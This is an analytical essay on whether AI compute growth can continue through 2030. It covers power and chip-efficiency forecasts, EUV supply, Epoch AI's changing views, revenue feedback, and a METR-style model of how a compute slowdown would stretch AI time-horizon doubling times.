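The forecast's growth rates for 2026 onward must refer to power, not computing speed, because five yearly growth factors that fall evenly from 2.2 to 1.25 multiply to about 14, close to the forecast's 12-fold rise in gigawatts. Power would then be growing by 25% a year in 2031. If efficiency also improves by 26% to 34% a year, computing speed would still be growing by 58% to 68% a year. Its growth would fall below 37% only if efficiency improved by less than 10% a year.

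The forecast may also be too pessimistic about the end of the period. If total capacity grows by more than a third in one year and by a quarter in the next, companies add fewer gigawatts in the second year than in the first. A limited supply of EUV machines would explain why additions stop growing, but not why they would shrink, since the machines keep working and chip makers keep buying more. Europe 2031 estimates that there will be about 700 machines by 2031, which could make chips for 780 to 870 GW of AI compute from 2026 onward if they made nothing else. Half of their capacity would be enough for 390 to 430 GW.

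Epoch AI's views have changed. Its 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 400 times the estimate for Grok 4, and to reach it, compute would need to grow only about threefold a year from July 2025. At fivefold a year, the largest run at the end of 2030 would use about 3.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, more than 15 times as much. So the report supports fast growth until 2030, but not the current fivefold rate for the whole period. In 2026, Epoch AI wrote that rapid capex growth was not guaranteed after that year, and that the compute growth behind AI progress could not continue unless the world changed fundamentally soon, though it did not expect a sudden stop.

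### What five years of growth would mean

Small differences in the annual rate become large over five years.

| Growth per year | Growth over five years | Time to grow tenfold | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3.1 times | 10.3 years | Europe 2031's forecast for 2031, in power |
| **1.37 times** | **4.8 times** | **7.3 years** | **Rate to be tested** |
| 1.55 times | 8.9 times | 5.3 years | Budgets up 10% a year, price-performance up 40% |
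| 2.5 times | 98 times | 2.5 years | Current capacity additions |
| 5 times | 3,125 times | 1.4 years | Current training compute of frontier models |

If the world's AI compute uses 30 GW at the beginning of 2026 and its efficiency improves by 26% to 34% a year, five years of 37% growth would require 34 to 46 GW. The 58 GW that US developers are already building would more than cover the increase, even if much of it goes to other uses. Five years at the current rate of 2.5 times a year would require about 680 to 920 GW, roughly the power needed to run the chips if all the EUV machines in Europe 2031's estimate made only AI chips. The current rate therefore probably cannot last until the end of 2030, while chips and power would easily allow 37%.

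### Could AI speed up its own growth?

The forecasts so far assume that AI does not change the economy that pays for it or the factories that produce it. Revenue is the most immediate way this could be wrong. Anthropic's revenue rose from about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026, and higher revenue lets a company commit to more compute. Epoch AI considers it natural to expect such growth to slow as companies approach the size of the world's largest firms, from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50% and finally 20% to 30% a year.

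If revenue grew by 20% to 30% a year, companies spent a constant share of it on chips, and price-performance improved by 37% a year, the amount of compute added annually would grow by about 64% to 78% a year.

AI could also shorten lead times, for example by designing projects or controlling construction robots. Epoch AI calls these effects very speculative and does not expect them to prevent a slowdown. Under GATE, an economic model, the world should invest $25 trillion in AI now, a result Epoch AI itself calls dubious. Dean expects little from automated chip design before 2028. He raises his projection of the average chip's efficiency at the end of 2027 from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of the H100, a gain of about 9%. New designs still have to be made in the same factories, which take years to build.

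### How a compute slowdown could slow AI progress

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures an AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the software tasks that the AI completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly.

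Their model has two parts. The time horizon, Y, depends on training compute, C, multiplied by A, which stands for how much better algorithms increase the value of each FLOP. Algorithms improve through experiments, which use compute E, and improvements may become harder to find as A rises:

growth rate of A = constant × E^λ / A^β,

where λ and β are positive constants. If E grows steadily, A settles at the growth rate that keeps the right side constant, which is λ/β times the growth rate of E. Whitfill and colleagues assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of the compute a company uses for research and development (R&D). With all growth rates continuous, this gives

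growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of R&D compute,

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. Because horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

They then apply OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. This moves the projected arrival of AI systems that complete one-month tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because AI reaches them later, when compute is growing more slowly.

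In OpenAI's data, R&D compute and the time horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so by the same method, if compute growth fell to 37% a year, the horizon would double about every 26 months instead of every seven. A tenfold increase would take more than seven years instead of about two. The paper's separate estimates of γ (0.454) and λ/β (0.95) give a doubling time of about 30 months.

The evidence for the model is limited. To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in each family use the same algorithms. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after an adjustment for how efficiently each model used its training compute. But they estimated most of the horizons from scores on other tests, and the line flattens somewhat for the largest models.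 If that flattening is real, a slowdown would delay one-week tasks by seven years instead of two.

The assumption about research matters more. The model treats compute as the only input to better algorithms, which rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without more chips. If AI systems can replace enough human research work, and research work is a real bottleneck, the time horizon could keep growing quickly while compute growth slows. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth would then cut the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%, but that calculation does not cover millions of AI systems doing research.

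The data also cannot show that compute caused the growth in time horizons. Two quantities that grow at steady rates will fit a proportional relationship whether or not one causes the other, and OpenAI's staff also grew steadily, by a factor of about 1.6 a year. A period in which compute growth slows but growth in the other inputs does not would provide better evidence.
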